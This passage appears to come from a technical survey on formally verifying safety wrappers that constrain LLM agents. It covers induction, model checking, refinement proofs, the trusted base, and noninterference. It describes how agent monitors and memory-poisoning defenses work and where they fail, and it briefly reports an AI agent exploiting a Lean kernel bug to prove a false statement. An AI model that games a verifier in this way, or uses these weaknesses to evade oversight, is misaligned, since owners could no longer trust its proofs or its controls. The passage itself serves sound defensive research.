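When the step condition fails, a verifier can often produce a counterexample consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The first check is whether the program can reach the counterexample's starting state.

If the program can't reach that state, the invariant is too weak, as with 80 spent and 50 pending. The wrapper may be fine, and the engineer should look for the fact that makes the state unreachable. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for verification problems, explicitly allows a counterexample to jump into any state that satisfies the invariant, even one that never occurs when the program runs.

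If the program can reach the state, the wrapper may have a real bug. For example, if the engineer forgot the line that clears `pending`, the verifier could report a state with 0 spent and 60 pending, where Confirm leaves 60 spent and 60 still pending, a sum of 120. A single proposal leads to that state, and even an honest language model could cause an overpayment. If the model pays 60, proposes 50, is refused, and confirms anyway, the wrapper pays the old 60 again, for a total of 120.

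A missing guard also gives a reachable counterexample, though it looks less plausible. Without the `if` in Propose, the verifier can start from the initial state and choose Propose(101). The engineer may think no sensible language model would do this, and may be right, but havoc is meant to avoid relying on that. The fix is to add the check, either in Propose or in Confirm. Checking as late as possible often makes the proof easier. With the check in Confirm, right before the money goes out, "spent is at most 100" would be inductive without any strengthening.

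A reachable counterexample can also mean that the engineer's invariant is false. In the two-step account, "either spent or pending is 0" fails when someone pays 60 and then proposes 40. Nothing is wrong with the wrapper, and the engineer should drop the invariant. *ExVerus* (2026), a tool that repairs proofs about Rust programs, checks whether the program can reach each counterexample. If the program can reach it, the tool replaces the invariant.

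The error message alone may not distinguish these cases. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) gives the example of a loop that moves items from one list to another while the total number stays the same. Someone placed an assertion about the total between the line that removes an item and the line that adds it, where the total is briefly one too small. The verifier reported only that the assertion failed, although the invariant was correct. The two-step account is in a similar state inside Confirm, after `spent` has gone up and before `paid` has.

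Finally, the solver may stop without finding a proof or a counterexample, which leaves open whether the condition is true. In one attempt that Cheng and colleagues examined, an agent using GPT-6 Astra had a promising plan for proving a database protocol correct, but it submitted the whole preservation argument to the solver as a single problem and kept resubmitting it when the solver failed. The usual remedy is to split the problem into smaller cases, like the four above.

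### Four ways to establish the result

An engineer can have a solver or a proof assistant check the inductive conditions, or can have a program search through the runs directly. The methods differ most in what they cover:

| Method | Covers | Engineer supplies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive proof with a solver | Runs of any length, numbers of any size | An inductive invariant | The solver may give up |
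| Proof in Lean | Runs of any length, numbers of any size | An inductive invariant and its proof | Writing the proof |
| Model checking without a bound | Runs of any length, for a finite formal model | The finite formal model | Too many states |
| Enumeration to a bound | Runs of up to k steps | The bound k | Longer runs remain unchecked |

**Deductive proof with a solver.** Dafny uses this method. For the Confirm case, the solver looks for values of `spent`, `pending` and `paid` that satisfy the invariant before the step and violate it afterwards. If it proves there are none, the case holds for all values, and the proof is no harder for a limit of a billion than for a limit of 100. Moon and Varshney report that Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through PocketFlow.

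In a Lean proof, a person or an AI writes out the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This takes more work than using an automatic solver, but it can handle properties that the solver can't. Jiang and colleagues use Lean to cover arbitrary strategies, arbitrary attackers and runs of any length. *Tether* (2026) also uses Lean, and either proves an agent policy by induction on the trace or finds a counterexample.

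Writing the Lean proof led Jiang and colleagues to correct their specification in three places. For example, an acknowledgement of pasted text has to go back to the channel the text came from. Sending it to the protected language model would reveal that somebody had pasted something, and one of the two main theorems would fail.

The kernel can contain mistakes. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug found with the help of an OpenAI model, and that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness problems. An AI agent had used one of those three to prove a false statement. Jiang and colleagues used version 4.31.0, which predates both fixes. A proof that wasn't written to exploit such a bug is unlikely to depend on one, and running it again on a newer version would be an easy way to make sure.

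A model checker run without a depth bound starts from the initial state and tries every action in each state it reaches, until it finds no new states. It needs no inductive invariant, because it visits only reachable states, and it can report the sequence of actions that leads to a violation. *Specula* (2026) uses TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+. TLC can search the whole state space or stop at a chosen depth.

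The two-step account has 5,151 reachable states. `paid` always equals `spent`, so a state is a pair of whole numbers (spent, pending) whose sum is at most 100, and there are 101 × 102 / 2 such pairs. The program can reach each state in at most three actions, by proposing the amount to be spent, confirming it, and then proposing the pending amount. There are infinitely many possible proposals, but the wrapper rejects every proposal above 100, so a single case can represent all of them. A search to depth four would find no new states, so it could stop there, and its result would hold for runs of any length.

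The number of states grows quickly. Counting the same limit in cents gives about 50 million states, and raising the limit to one million euros gives about 5 × 10^15. Designers therefore keep their formal models small. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reduces the control logic of an agent to 273 reachable states and checks five invariants in all of them, including that no tool call happens without a permission token. It also tests the checker on five deliberately broken versions of the model, and the checker finds a shortest possible counterexample for each.

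Even a complete search covers only the system size it is configured for. Cheng and colleagues describe a TLA+ specification of the MongoDB database that wrongly allowed one transaction to go through two routers with different timestamps. Model checking had missed the error because the configuration had only one router. An AI agent found it while the benchmark was being prepared.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) combines a search with induction to get past this limit. The system stores notes for an agent. Its safety rule lets a note from an untrusted source trigger a consequential action, such as a payment, only if two independent trusted sources support the note or the user approves that action. TLC first checked all 3,270 reachable states of a version with three memory slots and at most two sessions. It then started from every state that satisfies an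 inductive invariant, including unreachable states, and checked every possible next step.

The second check adds little to the first for a system of that size, but the reasons behind it don't depend on the size. Writing only fills empty slots, rephrasing a note changes only fields that the decision never uses, raising a note's authority requires the two trusted sources, and acting requires exactly what the safety rule demands. Louck concludes that the invariant holds for any number of slots and sessions, and says that this last part is an argument by hand. It looks convincing, but a machine-checked version would be better. Cao and colleagues found their invariants on small instances and then gave machine-checked proofs of them for protocols of any size.

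### Counting the traces up to a bound

The fourth method, enumeration to a bound, lists all runs up to a certain length and checks each one. In the scheme by Metere, a tool call is either one of d permitted capabilities or "other", so it has d + 1 possible outcomes. For each of these the second call again has d + 1, which makes (d + 1)² for two calls, and so on. The number of traces with k calls is

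(d + 1)^k.

With d = 10 and k = 8, this is 11^8, the 214 million traces counted earlier. The program doesn't need to search shorter runs separately, because each one is the beginning of a longer run and the program can check it on the way.

Checking every trace individually becomes infeasible for longer runs because the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of calls. At a billion traces a second, eight calls take about a fifth of a second, 15 calls take 48 days, and 20 calls take around 21,000 years. Metere also reports a result for 100 calls by a skill with three permitted capabilities, where the number of traces, 4^100, has 61 digits. That result came from the solver Z3, which treats the 100 calls as unknowns in one formula instead of listing the traces. The software released with the paper uses enumeration by default, so repeating the 100-call check requires connecting a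 solver first.

A bounded check can miss violations that occur after its last step. Suppose total spending must stay within 100, and a wrapper limits each payment to 10 but doesn't track the total. A check with k = 10 finds no violation because ten payments can't exceed 100, but an eleventh can bring the total to 110. A language model could exceed the limit just by continuing to pay bills.

Metere acknowledges this limit and covers longer sessions with a check during operation that compares the changes made with the log of approved calls. The bound of about 100 matches the number of calls between two such checks. But if the wrapper carries information from one block of calls to the next, such as a spending total, the second block may start from a state that a search from the initial state never visited. An inductive proof avoids this problem because its step condition covers every state that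 satisfies the invariant.

For simple rules, induction is also less work. Suppose the wrapper accepts a call exactly when its capability is on the permitted list, whatever happened earlier. Then a single step has only 11 cases to check, and induction extends the result to sessions of any length. Checking all 214 million traces would cover only sessions of up to eight calls.

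## Connecting the proof to the code that runs

Solvers, proof assistants and model checkers prove things about a formal model, but the owner's money depends on a program, which can differ from the model. Suppose a programmer writes the bill payer's wrapper in C and copies the check from the formal model: `spent + n <= 100`. Numbers in the formal model can be any size, but the C program stores each one in 64 bits, so a sum that reaches 2^64 starts again from 0. If 60 is already spent and the language model returns n = 2^64 − 50, the sum comes out as 10. The check passes, and the wrapper orders a payment of about 18 quintillion.

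The proof of the spending limit is correct, and the formal model refuses that payment. But this C program has a trace that the formal model lacks, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Engineers rule this out with a second proof, called a refinement proof, which shows that every step the concrete system can take matches a step the abstract one allows. The C wrapper fails this test because, with 60 spent, it makes a payment of 2^64 − 50, which the abstract machine can only refuse.

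### The proof style of IronFleet

Moon and Varshney take their proof style from work on distributed systems, programs that run on several machines and communicate by messages. In *IronFleet* (2015), Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues verified two such systems: a library that keeps identical copies of a service on several machines, and a store for looking up values by key. Both ran about as fast as comparable unverified systems.

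IronFleet describes each system at three levels and illustrates them with a lock that passes from machine to machine. The top level is a short specification. Its state is the list of machines that have held the lock so far, and each step adds one machine to the list. The middle level is the protocol, in which each machine has a flag and a counter and hands over the lock by sending a message. The bottom level is the code, which uses byte arrays and 64-bit numbers.

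The proof connects the protocol to the specification with a function f that maps every protocol state to a specification state. It shows that f maps the protocol's initial state to a permitted initial state of the specification, and that whenever the protocol can step from x to y, the specification can get from f(x) to f(y) in zero or more legal steps.

This is induction again, and it needs invariants for the same reason as before. For the lock, a suitable invariant is that either exactly one machine holds it or exactly one handover message is in transit.

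A similar proof connects the code to the protocol. In this proof, the engineers have to account for 64-bit numbers, so they would have found the bug in the C wrapper. They also have to show that when one machine turns a message into bytes, the receiving machine recovers the same message from those bytes.

The proof needs a way to refer to the code's effects on the outside world. Hawblitzel and colleagues use a journal, a variable that exists only in the proof and records every network send and receive with its arguments. A short main loop runs the verified code one step at a time and asserts after each step that the journal has grown by exactly the operations the step reported. Readers have to check this loop themselves. Moon and Varshney's boundary events serve a similar purpose for agents.

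### Two machines and a policy

Moon and Varshney describe an agent twice, as an abstract machine M and a concrete machine I. Each is a labelled transition system, which consists of states, a starting point and a set of possible steps. We write a step as in the induction, with the boundary event e next to the action a:

s –a, e→ s′

Both machines use the same action space 𝒜.

Suppose the programmer repairs the bill payer's C wrapper by counting down the money left instead of counting up the money spent. The bank's interface takes amounts in cents. In both machines, the language model can return `Pay(n)` for any whole number n below 2^64.

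| | Abstract machine | Concrete machine |
|---|---|---|
| State | `spent`, a number of any size | `left`, a 64-bit number |
| Start | spent = 0 | left = 100 |
| Accepts Pay(n) if | spent + n ≤ 100 | n ≤ left |
| New state | spent + n | left − n |
| Event if accepted | Paid(n) | Transfer(100n) |
| Event if refused | Nothing | Nothing |

The safety policy is a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true or false of each step. For the abstract machine, Π_M could be "if the event is Paid(n), then spent + n ≤ 100". For the concrete machine, Π_I could be "if the event is Transfer(c), then c ≤ 100 × left". Here, spent and left are the totals before the step. Because the predicate also covers the action and the next state, a policy can require that the amount sent is the amount the language model chose, or that the total changes by that amount.

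The engineer also supplies two relations. R pairs up states, and here it pairs `spent` with `left` when spent + left = 100. Q pairs up events, so Paid(n) goes with Transfer(100n), and Nothing goes with Nothing. The concrete machine refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

- Initial states match. The two machines start in states that R pairs up.
- Every concrete step has an abstract match. If R pairs s_M with s_I, and the concrete machine can take the step s_I –a, e_I→ s_I′, then the abstract machine can take some step s_M –a, e_M→ s_M′ with the same action, where R pairs s_M′ with s_I′ and Q pairs e_M with e_I.
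- Safety carries over. For every such pair of steps, Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M′) implies Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I′).

The repaired wrapper meets all three conditions. At the start, spent + left = 0 + 100 = 100. At each step, because the sum is 100, n ≤ left is equivalent to spent + n ≤ 100, so the two machines accept and refuse the same payments. After an accepted payment, the sum is (spent + n) + (left − n), which is still 100. Nothing can overflow, because `left` never exceeds 100 and the wrapper multiplies n by 100 only after checking that n ≤ left. For safety, Π_M gives spent + n ≤ 100, which implies n ≤ left and therefore 100n ≤ 100 × left, as Π_I requires.

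If the programmer had mistakenly multiplied by 1,000, the proof would fail at the step condition. A payment of 40 would produce Transfer(40000), and Q pairs Paid(40) only with Transfer(4000).

### The soundness theorem

The main theorem of Moon and Varshney has two premises:

- The abstract machine satisfies Π_M at every step of every trace, whatever actions the havoc supplies.
- The concrete machine refines the abstract machine.

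The concrete machine therefore satisfies Π_I at every step of every trace, no matter which oracle chooses the actions. An inductive proof like the one for the two-step account establishes the first premise, and the three conditions establish the second.

We prove the theorem by taking any oracle and any concrete trace it can produce, and building an abstract trace one step at a time. The two machines start in paired states. Each time the concrete machine takes a step, the step condition provides an abstract step with the same action and a paired event. This leaves the machines in paired states again, so the condition also applies to the next step. The resulting abstract trace has exactly the same actions as the concrete one.

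For example, the repaired wrapper might receive payments of 60, 50 and 40:

| Action | left | Concrete event | spent | Abstract event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 100 | | 0 | |
| Pay(60) | 40 | Transfer(6000) | 60 | Paid(60) |
| Pay(50) | 40 | Nothing | 60 | Nothing |
| Pay(40) | 0 | Transfer(4000) | 100 | Paid(40) |

Every action in the abstract trace belongs to 𝒜, so havoc allows the trace. By the first premise, Π_M holds at each step of that trace. Since safety carries over, Π_I holds at each step of the concrete trace, which completes the proof.

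The only fact about the oracle in this argument is that it returns members of 𝒜.

Refinement requires every concrete step to match an abstract one, but the abstract machine may have steps that the concrete machine never takes. An engineer who wants to allow for stricter rules can let the abstract machine refuse any payment. The repaired wrapper still refines that machine, and so does a wrapper that refuses every payment.

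### How a refusal becomes an event

The language model can return a forbidden action at any time, so the formal model needs a step for that case. Without one, the trace would stop there, as it does at a false `assume`. The real program would keep running, but the theorem would not cover anything it did afterwards.

Moon and Varshney therefore require both machines to be total, meaning that every state has a step for every action. When the wrapper refuses an action or returns early, the step produces a "stutter" event, which represents no effect on the outside world. In the bill payer, this event is called Nothing. Hawblitzel and colleagues instead let a low-level step correspond to no high-level step. With an explicit stutter event, each concrete step corresponds to exactly one abstract step, so the two traces stay aligned even if the language model proposes payments for a hundred rounds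 and the wrapper refuses them all.

A stutter event satisfies the spending policy because the policy restricts only payments. Treating the event this way is correct as long as no payment happens. If the wrapper recorded Nothing while a library it had called sent money, the formal trace would satisfy the policy even though money had left the account.

### From events to real effects

The theorem is about events, which are only values in a datatype. A corollary extends it to the outside world. If each externally visible effect of the deployed program corresponds to a concrete event, then every such effect satisfies Π_I. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity.

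Dafny doesn't prove this condition, and couldn't from the wrapper's source alone, because the condition also covers everything else on the machine that the agent can reach. The condition also requires each event to represent its effect accurately. Suppose the programmer writes Transfer(4000) to mean 40 euros, in cents, but the bank's interface takes whole euros. The bank then pays out 4,000 euros. All three refinement conditions still hold, because the mismatch is between the event and what the bank does.

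### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a graph of nodes connected by labelled edges. A node does some work, such as calling a language model, and emits an action. The runtime then follows the edge labelled with that action to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain contain a similar loop along with many more features.

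The verified part is this dispatch loop, with its four kinds of action. The policy expresses the limits on files, tools and steps as conditions on events. A read event needs a path inside the workspace, a tool-call event needs an approved tool, and a step event needs a step count below the maximum.

The loop adds only permitted events to its records, so three matching invariants about the recorded state follow. The one for file reads is that every recorded path starts with the workspace's path.

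The Dafny code has six modules:

| Module | Contents |
|---|---|
| Types | The action and event datatypes |
| BoundarySpec | The abstract machine and its safety predicate |
| Containment | The concrete machine |
| RefinementObligation | The statements that a refinement proof has to establish |
| RefinementProof | The proof of those statements for PocketFlow |
| MainTheorem | The soundness result for whole traces |

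Both machines are written as predicates, in the style of Hawblitzel and colleagues. `Next(c, v, v', evt)` is true if the machine with constants `c` can go from state `v` to state `v'` while producing event `evt`. Unlike a function that computes the next state, such a predicate can allow several next states.

Most of the proof is in two lemmas. `RefinementInit` covers the starting states. `RefinementNext` shows that if a legal concrete step starts from a state satisfying the inductive invariant, the invariant still holds afterwards, and translating the two states and the event into abstract ones gives a legal abstract step. The proof of the main theorem then follows the one above. One lemma builds the abstract trace, another shows that it is safe, and a third shows that the concrete trace is therefore safe too.

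Language models wrote most of this. Moon and Varshney built a seven-phase pipeline, which is itself a PocketFlow program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the concrete machine and the proof. The pipeline then runs validation checks on the result and passes it to Dafny. If a check or the proof fails, the repair phase may edit only the proof file, so it can't make a failed proof pass by weakening the main theorem.

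The pipeline ran four times on two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that looks up documents before it answers. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. This is little compute and time for a formal proof, though PocketFlow is also very small.

Dafny can translate its programs into Python, and Moon and Varshney run the translated version. The external method that stands for the language model becomes a call to a short piece of Python, the shim, which passes the request to whatever function the operator supplies. That function would normally prompt a language model and parse the answer into an `Action`. The ordinary PocketFlow library is different, handwritten code that the theorem doesn't cover.

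Moon and Varshney also tested the translated program on sequences that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence that the translation worked, but checking the recorded events can't reveal an effect the program failed to record.

### The trusted base, item by item

After all this, some things remain that the owner has to trust without a proof. Moon and Varshney list most of them, and each could fail in its own way:

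| Trusted item | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The concrete policy Π_I | It limits the total but not who gets the money |
| The state and event relations R and Q | A reader takes Paid(40) to mean 40 euros when it means 40 cents |
| Effect exclusivity | A plugin sends money without going through the loop |
| The parser, the shim and the operator's function | They pass the loop something that isn't an `Action` |
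| The Dafny verifier | It accepts a false proof |
| The Dafny compiler | The Python behaves differently from the Dafny source |

Below all of these are the Python interpreter, the operating system and the hardware, whose faults Moon and Varshney place outside the theorem.

Putting R and Q on the list looks stricter than the theorem requires. The theorem's conclusion involves only Π_I, and a badly chosen relation should make one of the three conditions fail. If an engineer paired every concrete event with Nothing, the step condition might become easy to prove, but Π_I would no longer follow from Π_M, because an abstract step in which nothing happens implies no limit on a transfer. But the relations matter to anyone who reads only the abstract policy, since they determine what that policy means for the real system.

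The concrete machine is still a formal model. Moon and Varshney write that their theorem establishes safety for this operational state machine, not for the running Python. The state machine leaves out concurrency, timing, side channels and hardware. Concurrency would matter for the bill payer if the wrapper handled two requests at once. With 100 left, two payments of 60 could both pass the check before either reduced `left`, and 120 would go out. This can't happen in the formal model, because each step finishes before the next begins.

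Hawblitzel and colleagues had the same problem with machines running side by side. They used Dafny to check that within each step the code receives all its messages before it sends any. They then argued informally that any real run is equivalent to one in which the steps happen one after another. Their argument relies on machines affecting each other only through messages, so it wouldn't cover two threads that share `left`. The simplest fix for the wrapper is a lock that makes it handle one payment at a time, though the lock then becomes part of the trusted base.

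Moon and Varshney name three possible sources of a safety failure in a deployed system:

- The refinement proof fails.
- An effect bypasses the modelled events.
- The policy doesn't express what the owner wanted.

Dafny reports a failed refinement proof, so an owner who waits for a successful one can rule out that cause of failure. Failures could still come from bypassed effects, incomplete policies or, by Moon and Varshney's account of the trusted base, errors in the verifier, the compiler or the shim.

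### Where verified systems have failed

Such errors do occur. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it with disrupted networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim | Verified protocol |
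|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The empty last column is impressive because protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many in the protocols. The proofs worked in the verified systems, where the bugs were in parts the proofs didn't cover.

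Most of the bugs were in the shim, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't escape those characters inside a command's arguments. A client could therefore hide a second command in an argument, and the server would run both. In an agent, the code that turns a language model's text into an `Action` plays the same role as the shim, and it has to handle text that an attacker may have influenced.

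Another Verdi bug occurred in a function that Coq had generated from verified source code. The function called itself once for every missing log entry, so when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed another server. The proof covered what the function computes, but not how much memory it needs.

Two of the three tool bugs in IronFleet could make the verification framework accept incorrect programs. The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it didn't require the server to recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The server did this anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include the feature. With the same omission,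 a bill payer could pay an invoice twice.

The study covered only three research prototypes and searched mainly the systems' own code, so it may have missed bugs in other trusted parts such as the operating system. Still, the results suggest looking first at the parts where the bugs were found, which made up a tiny fraction of the trusted base, typically a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at those lines, and the tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An agent's shim and parser are probably small enough to test in a similar way.

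### Other ways to connect a proof to code

Moon and Varshney write both the formal model and the program in Dafny, as do Hawblitzel and colleagues, which avoids translating between two tools. The drawbacks are that developers have to write their programs in Dafny and that the compiled code runs sequentially. *Igloo* (2020) keeps the abstract models separate and links them to verifiers for ordinary programming languages, some of which support concurrent programs. This link needs its own soundness proof.

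A system can also run the formal definition itself. In *Tether*, a single Lean definition is both the monitor that checks an agent's actions and what the proofs are about. If the definition runs too slowly, *Tether* suggests writing a faster version in a language such as Rust and comparing the two on many inputs. This comparison, called differential testing, can find disagreements but can't show that there are none.

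Some proofs stop before this stage. Jiang and colleagues use Lean to check their theorems about agent memory, but they argue in prose that the Lean model matches the system their paper describes. Lean gives only a warning when a proof has a gap, so they also publish a report of the axioms each theorem uses to show that the proofs are complete.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the PocketFlow verification or extended it to a larger framework. Moon and Varshney name LangChain as a natural next step. IronFleet, which Fonseca and colleagues count at 34,000 lines of Dafny and C#, shows that refinement proofs can cover much more code than PocketFlow contains. But its developers wrote that code with verification in mind, and an existing framework with dozens of actions and years of accumulated features would be harder to verify.

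The closest later work is *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), which verifies a monitor for permissions that an agent uses up, such as permission to send one email. A compiled Lean program checks each call before the tool runs, and the proofs are about the functions in that program. As usual, the trusted base consists of the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls back and forth, the Lean compiler and runtime, and the tools, which must have only their declared effects. The proofs also assume that calls arrive one at a time.

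Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also match steps, in their case to check that an agent can still do its work after its owner changes a policy. Refinement shows only that a program does nothing its specification forbids. Suppose a policy lists a permission to delete file B once, then a permission to delete file A once, and the monitor uses up the first permission that fits each deletion. The agent can delete A and then B. If the owner loosens the policy by extending the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The remaining one covers only A, so the agent can delete A again but not B.

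To rule this out, they match steps from the old policy to the new one. If every call that the old permissions allow has a matching allowed call under the new permissions, and the usage counts stay related, then every sequence of calls that used to work still works. In a test on 51 policy changes that they wrote themselves, the method approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. An approved change can still be unsafe. In one of their applications, which emails a report, raising the sending limit preserves every workflow but also lets the agent send the report twice.

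## Rules that hold for any output and rules that depend on the language model

The owner of the bill payer probably wants more from it than a spending limit. A fuller list might be:

- It never spends more than 100.
- It pays every invoice on time.
- Everything it tells the owner is true.
- Suppliers never learn the account balance.

The spending limit holds whatever the language model returns. The other desired properties are harder to prove, each for a different reason, but changing the wrapper helps with some of them.

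### Rules about actions and state

Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if it is a condition on the actions, their arguments, the boundary events and the state. The wrapper can test such a condition before it acts. Their examples of harms in this class include sending data to unapproved hosts, making irreversible payments, destroying files and tampering with monitoring. An agent can't do any of these without taking an action that crosses the boundary.

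The spending limit is easy to enforce because a refused payment changes nothing, but refusing isn't always safe. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2026) describes a household agent that may leave a lit stove unattended for at most 10 minutes. If the agent has already been out of the kitchen for nine minutes, a wrapper that refuses every further action will break the rule one minute later. The wrapper needs a safe action of its own, such as switching the stove off remotely, and must take it in time. So a rule about actions and state holds for any output only if the wrapper has a safe response to every action in every state it can reach.

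### Getting the task done

"Every invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property, a claim that something good eventually happens. Under havoc it is false, because in one possible trace the language model returns `Stop` in every round. If the wrapper refused `Stop`, the language model could still output questions for the owner forever. The wrapper could guarantee payment only by choosing the payments itself, which would make the language model unnecessary.

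A weaker promise can still hold for any output. For example, the owner might accept "by the due date, either the invoice is paid or I have received a warning", because the wrapper can send the warning from a timer whatever the language model does. The deadline also turns the promise into a safety property, because a finite trace can now show that the wrapper missed it. Wang and Wei make this conversion with a countdown. A trigger starts the countdown, and the required response cancels it. If the countdown runs out, the system enters a violation state, so the engineer has to prove that the system never enters that state. Havoc always supplies a value, but a real call to a language model can hang, so the wrapper needs a time limit on the call.

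Safety theorems don't measure how much work a system gets done, and safety measures can greatly reduce it. In tests with a simulated household agent, Wang and Wei used a monitor that estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe and halts it when this falls below 90%. The rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.63% to 2.60%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 59.38% to 10.42%. When the monitor warned the agent instead of halting it, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 14.07% and the agent completed 47.74% of its tasks.

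### Whether the text is true

The bill payer's language model can send the owner text with `Ask(question: string)`. The verifier treats a string only as a sequence of characters, so nothing in the formal model connects "You have spent 40" or "You have spent 90" to the variable `spent`. The engineer could make the wrapper check that every message contains the correct total, and could prove that it does, but if the total is 40, the false message "You have not spent 40" would also pass the check.

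Moon and Varshney therefore leave truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation out of their guarantee. Designers can often avoid the problem by having the wrapper write the important text instead of the language model. For example, if the action space has a `ReportTotal` action with no arguments, the wrapper can fill in the sentence "You have spent 40 of 100" from its own state, and the proof can then cover the number.

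Another approach translates text into a form that a verifier can check. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) presents the Formal Context Protocol, a method for checking AI-generated text, code, hardware and agents against the original request. For text, the method gives each sentence labels such as "states a feature" and then checks rules about the sequence of labels. A wrong label can therefore produce a wrong verdict. In a test on product-launch emails, two language models assigned the labels separately and disagreed on 1 of 189 decisions. But they also agreed on two labels that conflicted with the reference labelling, and one of those changed a verdict.

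### Keeping a secret

To see why secrecy is difficult, suppose the secret is a single bit, which is 1 if the account holds more than 1,000 and 0 otherwise. The language model's prompt contains this bit, and the model sends one bit to a supplier.

Secrecy here usually means noninterference, which requires that changing only the secret must not change anything an outsider can see. You can't tell from one trace whether this holds, because a run with secret 1 and output 1 may be a leak, or the output may have been 1 anyway. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, which *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) defines as a property of sets of traces.

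Here is what the supplier could see under havoc, next to a language model that simply copies the secret:

| Secret | Outputs allowed by havoc | Output of the copier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

In the formal model, a supplier who receives a 1 learns nothing, because both secrets could have produced it. The copier refines the formal model because it does only what that model allows, yet it reveals the secret completely. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) gives the same example as a set of eight traces, in which the final output bit is independent of the secret. Deleting the right four traces leaves a program that copies the secret to the output.

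Verification researchers call this the refinement paradox, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) cites a 1989 paper by Jacob that showed the problem. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement, since refinement aims to preserve the properties a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. That seems right, because the extra traces in the formal model hid the secret, and refinement is allowed to remove traces.

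A serious limitation of havoc proofs is that secrecy doesn't carry over from the formal model to a real system with fewer traces. Unlike the spending limit, secrecy depends on which other traces exist. The soundness theorem for refinement doesn't cover secrecy either, because its policy applies to one step of one trace at a time.

### Comparing two runs with the same language model

The remedy is to represent the language model as an arbitrary function f, instead of choosing a fresh arbitrary value at each call. The function takes everything the language model has received, plus some random numbers, and returns an action. The proof then compares two runs with different secrets but the same f and random numbers. If the wrapper gives f the same input in both runs, f returns the same action in both, whatever function it is.

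The engineer could ignore the prompt when proving the spending limit, but to prove secrecy, the engineer has to show that neither the prompt nor anything else the language model sees depends on the secret. If the balance is in the prompt, the proof fails, because f could be the copier.

A verifier can handle the comparison by self-composition, treating two copies of the system as one larger system. "Both copies have sent the same messages" is then an ordinary invariant of the larger system, which the engineer can prove by induction. Jiang and colleagues point out that model checkers can also prove such properties this way, but that checking a larger version of a one-run model doesn't prove them.

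The theorem about agent memory, that two runs with the same displays and decisions behave the same way, is a good example of a two-run proof, although it concerns integrity and not secrecy. The untrusted memory, which an attacker may have written, takes the place of the secret, and the protected language model takes the place of the outsider. The two runs have the same user input, random numbers, schedule and length, but their untrusted memory can differ in any way.

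The induction keeps the two runs matched. As long as the language model has seen the same things and used the same random numbers, it chooses the same next operation. The harder part is showing that the memory system's reply is also the same, which imposes some detailed requirements on the design:

- The language model receives a handle, such as "item 7", instead of the untrusted text.
- The handle's number depends on which operations the language model has made, and not on what the memory contains.
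- A search that finds nothing gives the same reply as a search that fails.
- Approved items have their own numbering, so an attacker can't shift their numbers by adding junk to the memory.

If the system broke any of these rules, an attacker could send a signal without getting any text past the user. The theorem doesn't cover signals sent through timing or through whether a run finishes.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a guarantee closer to secrecy, that untrusted text the user has not yet approved for any purpose can't leave through a web address, search query or file path unless the user approves that exact text for that exact tool. But once the user has approved text for any purpose, the language model can read it and, in the basic version of the system, could later put it into a web search. Owners who care about this need the stricter option, which also requires approval for each such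 tool.

*The LLMbda Calculus* proves noninterference, a secrecy guarantee, for every program in its language, including agents that write and run their own code. It tracks secrecy and integrity separately, so if a program deliberately relaxes one, the guarantee for the other still holds. The proofs treat the language model as an arbitrary function and are checked in Lean.

To make secrecy survive refinement, an engineer can add conditions to the refinement proof. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) requires that two step-by-step conditions, which together imply noninterference, carry over from the abstract system to the concrete one. The first is that actions an observer must not learn about leave the observer's view unchanged. The second is that two states that look alike to the observer still look alike after the same action.

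None of this helps if the language model needs the secret to do its job. For example, a model that pays bills may need to know the balance to decide which invoice can wait. *PACE* (2026) describes a weaker standard, which lets outputs vary slightly with the secret as long as no observer can tell two situations that differ only in the secret apart by more than a small amount δ. It uses this standard for comparison and doesn't claim to meet it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys injected instructions. This can separate the damage done by an attacker from leaks already in the plan.

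### Enforced, delegated and broken rules

A rule that fails under havoc may still hold as long as the language model behaves well. Shashank uses a pair of proofs for each rule to determine which rules depend on the model in this way and exactly what good behaviour they require.

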